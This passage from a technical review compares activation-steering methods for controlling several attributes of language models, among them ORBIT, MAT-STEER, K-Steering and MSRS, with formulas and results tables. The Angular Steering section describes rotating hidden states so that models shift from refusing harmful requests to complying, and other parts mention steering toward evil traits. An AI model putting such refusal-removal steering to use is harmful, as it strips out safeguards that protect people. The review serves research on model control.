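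| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 89.0 | 47.0 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 78.5 |

Clipping undid much of the damage from addition, but the model still did worse than with no steering. Parameterized steering improved all three scores, but orthogonalizing made each improvement slightly smaller.

The orthogonal method did less well in other tests. On Qwen3-8B, its average range was larger than addition's when the other attribute was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but smaller at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). In open-ended answers from Llama 2, which GPT-5-mini rated from 0 to 10, its average range was only 0.3 to 0.5 points larger than addition's. Parameterized steering without orthogonalizing had almost no effect on these answers, with ranges of 0.09 and 0.16, even though it had done well on multiple choice.

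Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate interference. Making a model less sycophantic, for example, still made it less warm. They suspect that better data would help, and that some attributes may need non-linear methods or steering at several layers.

### Turning the state instead of pushing it

Addition also makes the hidden state longer, which rotation avoids. Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that direction matters more than length, because the model rescales the state anyway. After rescaling, adding a vector is equivalent to turning the state towards that vector. If a state of length 20 is at right angles to the steering direction, adding a vector of length 10 turns it by 27 degrees, and adding one of length 20 turns it by 45 degrees. A longer vector turns the state further, but never by a full 90 degrees. Removing the steering direction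 by projection leaves the state at exactly 90 degrees to that direction.

Angular Steering sets the angle directly, within a fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of means at two points in every layer and use the one most similar to the others as the first axis, $b_1$. The first principal component of all these differences, after they remove its overlap with $b_1$, gives the second axis, $b_2$. If $h_P$ is the part of the state in this plane and $\theta$ is the target angle, then

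$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Suppose $h_P$ has coordinates $(3, 4)$, so its length is 5. Rotating it to an angle of 0 gives $(5, 0)$, 90 degrees gives $(0, 5)$ and 180 degrees gives $(-5, 0)$. The rotation doesn't change the state's length or anything outside the plane. An adaptive version rotates only states that have a positive dot product with $b_1$.

Vu and Nguyen apply this rotation to the rescaled copy of the state that each block reads, so the residual stream doesn't carry it forward directly. They therefore repeat the rotation before every attention and feed-forward block.

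They tested the method on refusal with six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10-degree intervals around the circle. All the models went from refusing to complying and back, though the effect on Gemma-2-9B was weak. At some intermediate angles, the models redirected the request or answered it only indirectly. Steering in a random plane had little effect on five of the six models.

Rotation changed behaviour about as strongly as addition. After tuning, the two methods had identical scores on one measure of compliance for all six models and differed by at most 2 points on another. Similar scores are to be expected, because the comparison used rotation within the plane of the state and the steering direction, where addition can reach most of the same angles. Rotation's advantage is that it is easier to tune, since it requires choosing one angle instead of an unbounded strength for each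 layer.

The fixed plane also made the text more stable. Perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model gives a text lower probability, stayed between 1.7 and 2.7 on Qwen2.5-7B at all angles, but rose as high as 33.5 when the plane depended on the state. Smaller models were less stable. Both 3B models often produced incoherent text without the adaptive version, and Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees even with it. Vu and Nguyen note that they chose the plane by a rule of thumb that may not suit other behaviours or models. Their method also handles only one attribute at a time.

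### One rotation for several attributes

Rotating separately for each attribute brings back the problems of addition. Ghasemi and colleagues tried several simple ways of combining rotations on Llama-3.2-3B, such as adding the changes each rotation would make, averaging them, or rotating for one attribute after the other. The table shows ratings for empathy and sycophancy out of 10 and coherence out of 100.

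| Combination | Empathy | Sycophancy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 | 92.8 |
| Sum of changes | 6.88 | 1.88 | 90.3 |
| Average of changes | 7.25 | 2.00 | 92.8 |
| Empathy, then sycophancy | 6.75 | 1.88 | 92.2 |
| Sycophancy, then empathy | 7.31 | 2.00 | 92.2 |
| ORBIT | 8.75 | 3.44 | 89.7 |

The simple combinations kept the text coherent but barely changed sycophancy. ORBIT, the paper's own method, raised both scores. Its advantage was much smaller for "concise" and "expert", whose vectors point in partly opposite directions. The mean of the two ratings was 7.03 with ORBIT, 6.91 with averaged changes and 6.63 without steering.

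ORBIT builds one space for all the attributes and performs a single rotation in it. For each attribute $k$, the first axis $b_k$ is the difference of means, rescaled to length one. The second axis is the first principal component of the paired differences, after removing its overlap with $b_k$. ORBIT then finds perpendicular directions that span the axes of all $K$ attributes, dropping any that are almost redundant. This gives a space of at most $2K$ dimensions.

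For each new token, ORBIT then checks which attributes are missing. An attribute's gate is

$$g_k = \max(0,\, -h \cdot b_k)$$

which is zero if the state already points towards the attribute and grows the further it points away. The gates determine a target direction:

$$r = \sum_k g_k b_k, \qquad t = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the state inside the shared space and $h_\perp$ is the rest, the new state is

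$$h' = \|h_{\text{in}}\|\,t + h_\perp$$

If every gate is zero, the state stays the same. Like Angular Steering, ORBIT makes this change before every attention and feed-forward block. The gates need no training. ORBIT's directions are fixed, but the gates make the shift depend on the token.

The rotation can still remove one attribute while adding another. Suppose the first axes of two attributes have a cosine of −0.4, and ignore the second axes for simplicity. If the state's dot products with both axes are −2, both gates are 2 and the rotation raises both dot products to +2. If the dot products are −3 and 1, only the first gate opens. The rotation then turns $h_{\text{in}}$ fully onto the first axis, and the dot products become about 3.0 and −1.2, so the second attribute, which was present before the rotation, is now missing.

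Ghasemi and colleagues designed a measure, geometric gain, to detect steering that improves one attribute at the expense of another. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the rating for attribute $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, its size is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln(|\Delta_k| + \epsilon)\right)$$

The gain is positive if every rating rises and negative otherwise. Changes of 4 and 1 give a gain of about 2, while changes of 4 and −1 give about −2, even though the average rating rises by 1.5. Negative values are harder to interpret. Changes of 9 and −1 give about −3, which looks worse than −2 even though the first attribute improved more and the second fell by the same amount.

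The table compares CAA and ORBIT on the sets of five tones and five traits. Each cell gives the result for two attributes, then for three.

| Model and set | Average increase: CAA | Average increase: ORBIT | Geometric gain: CAA | Geometric gain: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.44 / −0.13 | 0.81 / 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 0.74 / 0.41 | 2.27 / 1.83 | 0.49 / 0.11 | 2.32 / 0.99 |
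| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 0.93 / 0.41 | 1.37 / 0.38 | 1.18 / −0.02 | 1.42 / 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 0.03 / 0.05 | 1.78 / 1.39 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 1.29 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 0.69 / 0.58 | 1.11 / 0.49 | 0.26 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.58 / 0.35 | 1.67 / 1.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.67 / 1.22 |

ORBIT combined traits much better than CAA. When steering three traits at once, it kept 63–130% of the increase it achieved with one, while CAA kept 3–44%. ORBIT steered single tones more strongly than CAA but was no better at combining three, keeping 13–25% of the increase compared with CAA's 14–30%. ORBIT also acted throughout the network, while CAA added its vector at one layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared space.

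The positive geometric gains are averages over many combinations, and some attributes still got worse, although Ghasemi and colleagues take the gains as confirmation that all the target attributes improved together. With three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the rating for the weakest attribute fell by 0.99 on average, the same as with CAA. They also report the share of target attributes that improved, but for pairs of traits on the same model, the figures are 57% for ORBIT and 32% for CAA in the text, and 81% and 42% in the table.

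ORBIT had little effect on general ability: on most of six short benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's. It can also raise one attribute while lowering another. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the rating for "casual" from 1.50 to 8.19 and cut "expert" from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 94.7 to 84.4. This combination is fairly easy because casual answers tend to sound less expert.

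Much of ORBIT's effect comes from adding vectors. Rotation changes little when only a small part of the state lies in the shared space, so Ghasemi and colleagues include an optional boost. It shifts the state along each attribute's difference of means, in proportion to that attribute's gate. For pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, the average rating was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost, so the boost accounts for nearly four fifths of the increase. Doubling the boost raised the rating to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82.2 to 56.6, so ORBIT, like CAA, still needs its steering strength tuned.

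## The view that several attributes need shifts that depend on the input

A fixed steering vector moves every hidden state the same distance in the same direction, even if the state already shows the attribute or another vector is moving it too. On this view, this uniform shift is the main cause of interference between attributes, so the size of each shift, and perhaps its direction, should depend on the hidden state.

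Two earlier findings on single attributes support this view. Im and Li found that a difference of means can backfire when the model already prefers the intended answer, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt affects some tokens much more than others.

The interaction between shifts provides another argument. If the score for a behaviour has gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, its gradient after a shift $\alpha_1 v_1$ is approximately

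$$g + \alpha_1 H v_1$$

so the direction that raises the score fastest has changed. In the earlier example, where $f(h) = h_1h_2$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at the state $(1, 1)$ but $(1, 2)$ once the first vector has moved the state to $(2, 1)$. An operator who fixes both vectors in advance can adjust their strengths, but the second vector can't follow this change. A method that computes the second shift from the already shifted state can.

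Existing methods only partly implement this view. Some keep the vectors fixed and use gates to set how strongly each one acts on a token. Others also let the direction change with the input.

### MAT-STEER: one gate for each attribute

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-STEER, which learns a steering vector $v_k$ and a gate $G_k$ for each attribute $k$. The gate is a function of the hidden state with the same form as one of ITI's probes:

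$$G_k(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}}$$

Its value lies between 0 and 1. Training should bring it close to 1 where a token needs correction and close to 0 where the token already shows the attribute or has nothing to do with it. MAT-STEER multiplies each vector by its gate, adds the results to the hidden state and restores the state's original length:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(h)\,v_k, \qquad h' = \frac{\|h\|}{\|\tilde{h}\|}\,\tilde{h}$$

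There is no separate steering strength, because training also sets the length of each vector.

Here is one token with two gates, using invented numbers. The hidden state is $h = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. The truthfulness gate has weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so $w \cdot h + b = 2$ and the gate is 0.88. The toxicity gate has weights $(0, -1, 0)$ and $b = -1$, which gives −2 and a gate of 0.12. If the vectors are $(0, 2, 0)$ for truthfulness and $(0, 0, -2)$ for toxicity, the sum is

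$$\tilde{h} = (2,\; 1 + 0.88 \times 2,\; 2 - 0.12 \times 2) = (2,\; 2.76,\; 1.76)$$

This vector has length 3.84, and rescaling it to length 3 gives $(1.56, 2.16, 1.38)$. For another token, with $h = (-2, 1, 2)$, both gates are 0.12 and the state moves only slightly, to $(-2.04, 1.26, 1.80)$. A fixed sum of the two vectors would have shifted both tokens' states by $(0, 2, -2)$, which has length 2.8, almost as long as the states themselves.

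The next block rescales the state, so restoring its length matters only further on. If steering had made the residual stream longer, the outputs of later blocks would be smaller relative to it.

MAT-STEER computes each gate from the original state, so the gate adapts directly to the input but can adapt to the other gates' shifts on the same token only through training. The method acts at one layer, the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B, and only on the tokens of the user's question, which then influence the generated tokens through the attention heads.

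### Matching whole distributions

Instead of aligning only the averages, MAT-STEER trains its gates and vectors so that negative states, meaning those from untruthful or toxic answers for example, come to resemble positive ones as a whole distribution. It measures the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a similarity between two states:

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\|x - y\|^2 / 2s^2}$$

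This is 1 if the states are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Nguyen and colleagues set the width $s$ to 2. With $P$ for the positive states and $Q$ for the shifted negative ones,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \underset{x, x' \in P}{\text{mean}}\;k(x, x') + \underset{y, y' \in Q}{\text{mean}}\;k(y, y') - 2\,\underset{x \in P,\, y \in Q}{\text{mean}}\;k(x, y)$$

The terms cancel if the two sets have the same distribution. Otherwise, states are on average more similar within the sets than between them, so the result is above zero.

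Suppose the positive states lie at 3 and 5 along a line, and the negative ones at −2 and 2. The squared discrepancy is 0.74. A fixed shift of 4 aligns the averages but leaves the negative states too far apart, at 2 and 6, so the discrepancy only falls to 0.16. A vector of length 6 with gates of 0.83 and 0.5 moves the negative states by 5 and 3, to 3 and 5, which brings the discrepancy to zero.

MAT-STEER sums this loss over all the attributes and applies every gated vector to every attribute's examples. A truthfulness vector that pushed toxic examples away from their target would therefore raise the loss. But the loss compares states at the layer where the vectors act, not the resulting text, so it doesn't measure interactions that arise in later layers.

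Three penalties discourage unnecessary or conflicting shifts. With $P_k$ and $N_k$ for the positive and negative states of attribute $k$, they are

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \sum_k \sum_{h \in P_k} G_k(h)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_k \sum_{h \in N_k} |G_k(h)|, \qquad L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{j \neq k} \cos^2(v_j, v_k)$$

$L_{\text{pos}}$ keeps gates nearly closed on states that already show the attribute. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ applies to states that lack it, so a gate opens there only if the better match outweighs the penalty. Using absolute values instead of squares matters for small gates. At a gate of 0.1, the slope of the square is only 0.2, while the slope of the absolute value is still 1, so training keeps pushing the gate down. (It never reaches exactly zero, because the gate's formula doesn't allow it.)

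$L_{\text{orth}}$ pushes the vectors towards right angles without forcing them there, so related attributes can still share part of a direction. In the question-answering experiments, its weight was 0.1, compared with 0.9 for each of the other two terms.

### Results for three and five attributes

Nguyen and colleagues trained each method on TruthfulQA, Toxigen (toxic language) and BBQ (social bias) together, then tested it on each benchmark separately. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in percent on Llama-3.1-8B. For TruthfulQA, accuracy is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers. LITO is a later variant of ITI that adjusts the steering strength for each question.

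| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 |
| Prompting with examples | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-STEER | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

ITI improved all three scores, by 2.8, 4.5 and 1.7 points, so a fixed shift could improve one attribute here without worsening another. MAT-STEER improved them more, by 12.0, 9.5 and 8.6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, ITI gained 4.0, 5.9 and 3.0 points and MAT-STEER gained 10.3, 8.1 and 5.9.

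ITI probably could have scored higher. It used one set of directions computed from the pooled data and the settings its developers chose for TruthfulQA, while MAT-STEER's layer and penalties were tuned for these tasks. The table also doesn't show whether one answer can be truthful, unbiased and non-toxic at once, because each question tests only one of these.

HelpSteer, a dataset of written answers, comes closer to testing that. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-STEER won 71.56% of comparisons against ITI, 67.59% against prompting, 62.88% against preference fine-tuning, 59.75% against ordinary fine-tuning and 55.82% against LITO. Its lead over ITI and ordinary fine-tuning grew as the number of target attributes rose from one to four.

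An answer can win on its average score by gaining more on one attribute than it loses on another, so the average can hide a conflict between attributes. The training data also counted high verbosity as desirable, and a longer answer may well seem more complex and more helpful too. The win rates are good evidence that MAT-STEER improves answers by this standard, but weaker evidence that it controls five attributes independently.

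A test on 100 toxic and 100 neutral texts from another dataset gives more direct evidence that the gates work as intended. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic texts and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the gates for the other attributes averaged 0.14 and 0.12. MAT-STEER intervened on about 3.9 tokens in a toxic text and 0.6 in a neutral one, and 86% of the toxic texts became neutral. Nguyen and colleagues published no such measurements for truthfulness or bias, which depend less on individual words and may be harder for a gate to detect.

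### K-Steering: following the gradient of a classifier

K-Steering also changes the direction of the shift. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one non-linear classifier to recognize all the attributes from a hidden state. At run time, the method moves the state in the direction that most increases the classifier's scores for the wanted attributes and decreases its scores for the unwanted ones.

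With a linear classifier this would only add a fixed vector, because the gradient always points along the classifier's weights, as with ITI's probes. The classifier in K-Steering has two hidden layers of 256 units, but a single layer is enough to show the difference. Its score is

$$\ell(h) = \sum_j u_j \max(0,\, a_j \cdot h + c_j)$$

and its gradient is the sum of $u_j a_j$ over the units that are active, meaning those for which $a_j \cdot h + c_j$ is positive. Take two units with $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$, both $u_j = 1$ and both $c_j = 0$. At the state $(1, -1)$ only the first unit is active and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(-1, 1)$ it is $(0, 1)$. At $(-1, -1)$ neither unit is active, so the gradient is zero and the state would not move at all, even though it shows the attribute least.

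With $T$ for the attributes to strengthen, one step of K-Steering is

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha}{|T|} \sum_{k \in T} \nabla \ell_k(h)$$

and attributes to avoid enter in the same way with a minus sign. This is still an average of separate shifts. Each one depends on the input, but not on the others, because all the gradients come from the original state. Only with several steps does K-Steering take account of earlier shifts, since it then computes the gradient again after each move. The main experiments used a single step at one layer, so they test whether the direction should depend on the input, but not whether it should depend on the other shifts.

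Oozeer and colleagues created two datasets in which several attributes can occur in the same answer. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in any of six tones, such as casual or expert. DebateMix has 978 debate questions for ten argumentative styles, such as moral framing or drawing an analogy. They compared K-Steering with averaged CAA vectors and with Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which finds steering vectors without labels. For every method and combination of attributes, they used the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as coherent.

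Another classifier computes the scores from the hidden states in the model's last layer. Each cell lists the average increases in the probability of the target attributes for CAA, DCT and K-Steering, in that order.

| Dataset and model | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.07 |
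| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 / 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.09 |

K-Steering scored highest in 13 of the 15 cases and tied with DCT in another. CAA did better in the remaining case, pairs of tones on Mistral-7B, although the paper claims that K-Steering did best in all of them.

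Much of the large drop from one attribute to three follows from the scale. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so three target tones can average at most 0.33. The six tones average 0.17 before steering, so the largest possible increase is 0.83 for one tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. On OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of these maximums, so its effect didn't clearly weaken as more tones were combined.

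The scoring classifier has the same design as the one K-Steering uses to steer, which may bias the scores towards K-Steering over CAA. As a check, Oozeer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the text itself for the attribute combinations on which the two methods differed most. K-Steering scored higher in 10 of 15 cases, but in only two of the five that combined three attributes.

K-Steering's advantage over CAA also disappeared when both methods acted at every layer. In six tests of steering towards one debate style and away from another, each method did better in two, and they tied in the other two. A constant vector applied at every layer may therefore achieve much of what an input-dependent shift achieves at a single layer.

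K-Steering did not change accuracy on 171 exam questions from MMLU, while CAA lowered it by 2 to 5 points on Llama-3.2-3B. This may mean that K-Steering does less damage, or that it hardly acted on these prompts. As published, the algorithm averages the classifier's scores over all tokens before it takes the gradient, which divides the shift at each token by the length of the text. This makes the shift smaller on long prompts, such as the ones in this test, which include worked examples.

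### MSRS: shared and private directions

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each attribute several directions of its own and let all attributes share some others. Their method, MSRS, finds the shared directions from the average hidden states of all the datasets, and then finds each attribute's private directions in what remains. These directions are the rows of a matrix $R$, which training then adjusts. The shift is

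$$h' = h + R^\top \text{diag}(m(h))\,(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here $Rh$ lists the state's current positions along the directions, and $Wh + b$ lists new positions that depend on the state. Each gate in the mask $m(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the distance to the new position the state moves. MSRS therefore adapts both the amount and the direction of the shift. Its training loss includes the model's error on the correct responses, so unlike MAT-STEER it learns from the model's output.

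On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MSRS raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.6 to 56.3 and BBQ accuracy from 60.8% to 64.5%. ITI reached 54.3 and 61.2%, but it cut the rate at which the model refused harmful requests from 49% to 28%, while MSRS raised it to 53%. In this comparison, MAT-STEER scored 49.7 on TruthfulQA, below ITI. Nguyen and colleagues ranked MAT-STEER above ITI using a different model and training data, but the reversal suggests that the ranking depends heavily on who runs the methods.

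MSRS also lost most of its effect as the number of attributes grew. Jiang and colleagues trained it on random sets of up to ten attributes and averaged the results for each one.

| Attributes | TruthfulQA | BBQ (%) | Instruction following (win rate, %) | Refusal of harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 35 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 36 | 53.0 |
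| 5 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 26 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 8 | 50.3 |

Steering two attributes at once worked as well as steering one, but steering ten made bias and instruction following worse than no steering did. Jiang and colleagues think a few attributes, such as refusal and style, come to dominate the shared directions. Input-dependent shifts and separate directions may therefore postpone interference more than they prevent it.

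### Imitating a prompt token by token

The clearest test of whether the amount should vary comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, because they compared fixed and variable strengths with the same kind of vector and the same training. Their shift is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

The direction $v$ is fixed, and the middle factor sets its strength at each token. Unlike MAT-STEER's gate, this factor can be exactly zero and has no upper limit. Heyman and Vandeputte train the vector and its strength to reproduce the hidden states that the model has when prompted for the attribute, whereas MAT-STEER trains its gate to act where an attribute is missing.

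They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The table gives the average trait score at the steering strength where coherence was 80, with both scored out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, variable strength, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
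| Trained vectors, fixed strength, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained vectors, variable strength, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

With steering at one layer, varying the strength added 10 to 12 points. But on the two Llama models, training the fixed vector had already added 33 to 39 points over the difference of means, so most of the improvement did not require a shift that depends on the input. With steering at all layers, varying the strength made almost no difference, much as with K-Steering. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers move the effect of a constant shift to the right tokens.

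Varying the strength mattered far more for instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. With a vector at one layer, four models followed 11–19% of these instructions when the strength was fixed and 55–66% when it varied. With vectors at all layers, variable strength still did better on three of the four models. For some instructions, no single direction could reproduce the effect of the prompt, which suggests that the direction sometimes has to vary too. These experiments steered one attribute at a time, so they support gates in general but don't show that gates reduce interference between attributes.

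### What the added flexibility costs

These methods do not need much more labelled data than CAA. For HelpSteer, Nguyen and colleagues used 500 positive and 500 negative examples per attribute and trained on 40% of them. MAT-STEER scored 60.05 on TruthfulQA with a tenth of its usual training data, higher than fine-tuning on the full set. Heyman and Vandeputte generated about 1,000 positive responses for each trait, which requires another model to check the responses but no human labelling.

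Adding an attribute takes more work with MAT-STEER and MSRS than with CAA, where an operator computes one more vector and leaves the others alone. MAT-STEER's losses tie all its vectors and gates together, so adding an attribute means retraining them all. When Nguyen and colleagues added a science quiz to the three question-answering datasets, average accuracy on the original three fell by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. MSRS also has to find its shared directions again. For three attributes, this takes about 15 minutes on one older GPU with 1,000 examples per attribute, and training takes another half hour with 500 per attribute.

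Without retraining, K-Steering can combine any attributes its classifier was trained on, but Oozeer and colleagues searched for a new steering strength for each combination. Each search took 12 rounds of 20 generated texts, and ten debate styles have 175 combinations of up to three.

Adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation when the model runs, whereas a gate must be recalculated for each token. MAT-STEER computes one dot product per attribute. K-Steering's classifier uses about 850,000 multiplications per token for hidden states of 3,072 numbers, and about as many again for the gradient. This is hundreds of times the computation needed to add a vector, but less than a thousandth of what a model with 3 billion parameters already uses. Jiang and colleagues measured a slowdown in Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 17% with MSRS and 8% with CAA.

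## The points in dispute between the two views

Few methods fit only one view. ORBIT combines fixed directions with gates, and MAT-STEER uses gates to control fixed vectors. But the two views lead to different predictions about where interference comes from and what would reduce it.

### Vectors, examples or attributes

Two attributes can conflict for three reasons. Their vectors may overlap, which algebra can correct. The examples for one attribute may also show the other, which better examples can fix. Or it may be impossible for a text to have both attributes, in which case no method can produce both.

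Warmth and sycophancy are a good test case, since a chatbot that offers psychotherapy should be warm without simply agreeing with the patient. Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model toward more warmth and less sycophancy. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer to the alternative, and how often it preferred a very warm answer to a very cold one.

| Steering | Sycophancy (%) | Warmth (%) |
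|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonal parameterized | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector cost 35 points of warmth, and the warmth vector was too weak to make up for it. The earlier four-run formula gives the interaction between the two vectors:

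$$30.0 - 26.5 - 66.0 + 61.5 = -1.0$$

This is close to zero, so nearly all the lost warmth is a side effect of the sycophancy vector alone. That supports the view that fixed vectors only need to be combined carefully. But correcting the overlap recovered just 12 or 13 points, and warmth stayed at least 18 points below its unsteered level. A supporter of gates would reply that the sycophancy vector should act only when the user has said something false, which would leave other answers as warm as before. Ogasawara and colleagues did not test this.

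They believe that some of their examples show both traits, although each was meant to show only one. Their published checks give little support for this, at least for the warmth examples. Language models wrote five answers, from very cold to very warm, to each of 1,000 prompts, and were told to keep the facts and the degree of agreement the same. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the answers without seeing the warmth labels. In 503 of the prompts, the user held a false belief that a correct answer had to contradict, and no answer endorsed that belief, however warm it was. If the examples do mix the traits, the sycophancy questions are the likelier source, because these checks did not cover them.

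The review also suggests that an answer can be warm without being sycophantic, since hundreds of very warm answers did not endorse the user's mistake. Yet when Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the training examples along the two vectors, almost none fell in the "warm and not sycophantic" region. Either the vectors measure the traits poorly, or the steered model represents warm corrections and flattery in much the same way. The paper cites a 2026 study which found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic, so the link between the two traits may not be specific to these vectors.

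Incidental features of the examples can also create a conflict. The very warm answer was longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of the prompts, so a warmth vector may partly encode length and appear to conflict with conciseness, although a warm answer can be short. TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. In another study that the paper cites, a classifier that used only negation, hedging and length scored 0.715 at telling true answers from false ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

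Some goals exclude each other. Nguyen and colleagues tested MAT-STEER on questions that come after a false passage, such as one claiming that wood is magnetic. When asked why a branch floats, a model must choose between the true answer and the one that fits the passage. The published examples are inconsistent, because the answer marked correct is the true one in two of them and the passage's in one. In free text, a model could report the passage's claim and then correct it, but it can't do both on a multiple-choice test.

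ToneBank's tones conflict less completely. Its "expert" prompt requires advanced terminology and research citations, "casual" requires simple language, and "concise" rules out elaboration. Steering can only produce a compromise between such goals or prioritize one. A gate helps if the goals apply at different tokens, for example if only an answer's recommendation has to be cautious, but not if every sentence has to be both technical and simple.

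The angle between two steering vectors does not show whether their attributes are opposites by definition or could be combined in one answer. Ghasemi and colleagues measured an average cosine of about −0.52 between the vectors for honesty and dishonesty, which are opposites by definition. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" also point in partly opposite directions, although an answer can be both short and expert.

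A crossed set of examples could separate these explanations. For questions where the user is mistaken, researchers would collect warm and cold answers that agree with the user, and warm and cold answers that disagree. With $\mu_{WA}$ for the average hidden state of warm, agreeing answers, and $C$ and $D$ for cold and disagreeing, the warmth vector is

$$v_W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{WA} - \mu_{CA}) + (\mu_{WD} - \mu_{CD})\right]$$

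Agreement is the same within each difference, so it cannot enter the vector by accident. A sycophancy vector built in the same way would hold warmth constant. If subtracting it still made answers colder, the cause would lie in the model and not in the examples. The same data also give

$$r = (\mu_{WA} - \mu_{CA}) - (\mu_{WD} - \mu_{CD})$$

If $r$ is close to zero, a cold answer needs the same shift to become warm whether or not it agrees with the user, so a fixed vector is enough. If $r$ is large, the right shift depends on whether the answer agrees, and $v_W$ is off by half of $r$ in both cases. Writing warm answers that disagree also directly tests whether the two attributes are compatible.

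### How much orthogonality contributes

Both views recommend keeping steering vectors nearly at right angles. They disagree about whether this does most of the work. Nguyen and colleagues removed one component of MAT-STEER at a time and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.94 | – |
| Without restoring the state's length | 59.88 | −2.06 |
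| Without the orthogonality penalty | 59.69 | −2.25 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 58.08 | −3.86 |
| Without protection of good examples | 57.37 | −4.57 |

The paper's text reports a loss of 3.86 points from removing the protection of good examples, but its table lists that figure for the sparsity penalty and shows a loss of 4.57 points from removing the protection.

The two penalties on the gates therefore mattered more than orthogonality. The same was true when Nguyen and colleagues started from distribution matching alone, which scored 53.82, and added one penalty at a time. Sparsity added 2.91 points, protection of good examples added 1.66, and orthogonality added 0.55. This favours the input-dependent view, since the gates decide when each vector acts. But the test set has only about 400 questions and the table gives one score per version, so differences of a point or two may be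 noise.

The ablation measures only truthfulness, so it cannot show that conflict between attributes fell. The orthogonality penalty may have kept the toxicity and bias vectors from disturbing truthful answers. It may also have limited training in some generally useful way, or improved truthfulness while worsening the other two attributes. We would need toxicity and bias scores for the same versions to distinguish these explanations.

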